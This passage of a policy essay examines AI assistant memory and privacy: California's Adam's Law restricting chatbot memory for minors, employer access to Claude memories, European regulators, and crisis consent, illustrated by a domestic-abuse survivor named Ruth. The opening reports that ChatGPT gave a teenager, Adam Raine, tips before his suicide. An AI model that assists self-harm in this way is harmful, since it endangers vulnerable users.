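Parents can already manage memory on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI. In September 2026, California passed Adam's Law, which will give parents much more say. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

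The main duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to companion chatbots. The law defines these chatbots by what they can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for users under 18, and only a parent can turn it on. It stays off for a child without a linked parent account. The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company can let them reopen stored chats if it doesn't use those chats to build a lasting profile, and the law appears to allow memory by default if the company adds safeguards, such as preventing memory from extending earlier conversations about high-risk topics.

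The law may affect adults too. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone, and can't change a user's default settings unless it actually knows that the user is an adult.

Leaving this decision to a parent is reasonable for most children. A 12-year-old can hardly foresee what a stored disclosure might mean at 20. But if a 15-year-old tells an assistant about abuse at home, the parent who controls the settings may be the abuser. Turning memory off keeps the subject out of later conversations, but the chat itself may remain, because the law defines memory as the use of old chats. Under the law, parents can also still request their child's data through California's privacy law.

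An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete children's chats within 48 hours unless a parent allowed memory, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1119* (2026). The final definitions omit this 48-hour deletion mode. It would have protected the girl from a parent who asked for her chats a week later, but it might have destroyed the earliest record of her complaint.

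The problem extends beyond abuse. When California was considering a law on social media feeds in 2024, groups advocating for LGBTQ+ young people warned that parents might choose settings that shared sensitive information about a child (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs California bill to limit 'addictive' social media feeds for kids*, 2024). A fairer rule for teenagers would require a parent's permission to turn memory on but let the teenager refuse it. Giving permission shouldn't by itself entitle the parent to read the memories.

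### Employers and clinicians

An employer that provides Claude decides whether its staff can use memory, which is off by default for organisations. Anthropic requires a separate permission for sensitive topics, and even if the employer grants it, Claude saves nothing on these topics until the employee opts in. The account's owners can't view or edit the memories Claude saves for an employee.

But an organisation's administrators can export these memories, along with incognito chats, which employees might reasonably expect to be private. If an owner turns memory off for the organisation, Anthropic permanently deletes every employee's memories, so an employer can erase a disclosure that an employee wanted to keep. Someone who tells Claude about a miscarriage while using a work account should assume that her employer could read it.

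An employer has good reason to control what an assistant stores about its customers and projects, but that doesn't justify holding its employees' health disclosures. It should be able to forbid sensitive memories on its accounts. If it allows them, its exports should exclude them. The same should apply to tools like Yuna, which invite people to confide through a service their employer provides. Adam's Law won't protect these employees, because it exempts chatbots that organisations provide only to their own workers, even those under 18.

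Clinicians are better placed than companies to define a warning sign, and Jewell wants them to keep reviewing a tool's rules after it launches. They can help decide what belongs in a safety note and when it should expire. But they don't know Ruth, and no clinician is responsible for how she uses a general assistant. By contrast, a therapist who gives a patient a tool to use between sessions can agree with the patient on what it should keep.

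### Regulators

European regulators have started to identify memory as a risk, but their guidance so far sets no retention periods. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, has drafted privacy guidelines for systems built on language models. According to Rijo (2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*), the draft raises concerns about memory functions that keep conversation history indefinitely. It also recommends that organisations running AI agents keep an inventory of everywhere the agents store memories. The guidelines interpret an existing treaty and add no new duties. The Council's committee planned to adopt them in November 2026.

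In July 2026, France's privacy regulator published a note on AI agents that names persistent memory as one of four areas of risk. The note is exploratory and sets no requirements, according to *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless.

Existing law is more useful to Ruth for now. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. She could use Britain's version of that right to correct a summary that called her relationship a marriage. California's right of correction can cover more, because the state's privacy law expressly treats inferences a company uses to profile someone as personal information.

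### Consent on a bad night

When Ruth writes in March that she can't see the point of going on, she is in no position to consider a retention policy. If the assistant asks whether it may remember what she said, she might say yes to get past the question, and she might feel as if she were filling in a form. Asking her the next week isn't much better, because it brings the subject back when she may be trying to think about something else.

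The assistant should therefore not ask. It should save nothing from that night to ordinary memory and let any safety note expire. If she returns to the subject, it can offer to remember what would help, such as which friend she likes to call. Any choice she makes about memory during a crisis should be easy to reverse, and the assistant shouldn't assume it applies to everything she says later.

She can't switch off the safety note, so it overrides her choice. That may protect people who wouldn't ask for help. But others may stop confiding in the assistant if they know it keeps a record whatever they choose, as some refugees and torture survivors did with doctors. OpenAI's tests didn't measure whether this happens.

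A compulsory note is easier to defend if the company publishes how long it keeps the note and uses it only for safety. Ruth should also be able to read and correct it. Showing it on the kitchen tablet could expose her, so the company should display it only after a fresh login and separately from the memory summary.

Adam's Law requires companies to keep records much longer in the most serious cases. A company must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent because a child seemed in imminent danger of self-harm, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. It can't delete the child's account during that time. Three years is reasonable for a locked record that the model never receives and that a family may need as evidence, but it would be far too long for a note that shapes everyday answers.

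### People who never agreed

Ruth's account includes her son and her former partner, and neither agreed to appear in it. Asking for their consent isn't practical, because a message to her former partner would tell him that she has been talking about him. Similarly, asking her sister for permission to remember an abortion would reveal that Ruth had mentioned it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on 4 December that when someone connects an AI agent to their email or messages, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read what they send (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). Several companies had planned to train models on such messages and have promised the regulator that they won't. The statement is about training, so it doesn't settle what an assistant may remember about the sender.

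Since the assistant can't ask these people, it should keep less about them. It doesn't need the name of Ruth's former partner to keep her address private, and it can plan a party without a record of what her son saw. Leaving out these details will make the people involved harder to find in a stolen database, though it won't hide them from someone who knows the family.

Ruth should be free to write whatever the letter requires without her former partner's consent. If people needed their attacker's consent to describe an assault, an assistant couldn't help them. The limits should apply to what the assistant keeps for later conversations.

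### Ruth's letter

In January, the assistant should use everything Ruth tells it, because the letter needs it. It should save nothing to memory while they work. When the letter is finished, the assistant can ask, "Would you like me to remember anything from this chat?" This question reveals nothing to a relative who sees the screen.

If Ruth says yes, the assistant can suggest three arrangements. First, the full account stays in the chat, which she locks. The lock should make the account safer than it would be on the open kitchen tablet, where it would be closer to the model's 1% case and not worth keeping. Second, a summary, "Transfer requested for safety reasons", is available only when she asks about housing. Third, the instruction "Never put my address in anything public" applies everywhere and doesn't expire. ChatGPT already offers locked chats, but Ruth would have to arrange most of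 the rest herself.

If the housing association refuses, she can open the locked chat and start her appeal without describing the violence again. If it offers her a flat, the assistant can ask after the move whether she still needs the chat. She might want a copy for a solicitor, in case she decides to report her former partner. If there is already a police investigation, she should talk to a solicitor before deleting anything. Otherwise, the company can delete the chat and the summary, and tell her the date by which the backups will be gone.

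When she plans her son's party, the software should leave the January account and the March safety note out of the model's input. If she wants to put the new address on a public invitation, the instruction gives the assistant enough reason to suggest sending the address privately. In November, the assistant can offer to check the picture of her living room for anything that shows where she lives. If a visitor picks up the tablet and asks what the assistant knows about Ruth, the assistant should require a new login before answering.

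If Ruth had ignored the question in January, the account would have stayed in her ordinary chat history, and the assistant would have had no instruction about her address. It could still offer to check for street signs and location tags whenever anyone posts a picture of their home. That would protect Ruth without a record of the violence, and it would also help people who have never told the assistant why they need it.

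Only the instruction should last for years. The assistant could occasionally ask whether she still wants her address kept out of public posts. If she says no, she shouldn't have to explain why.
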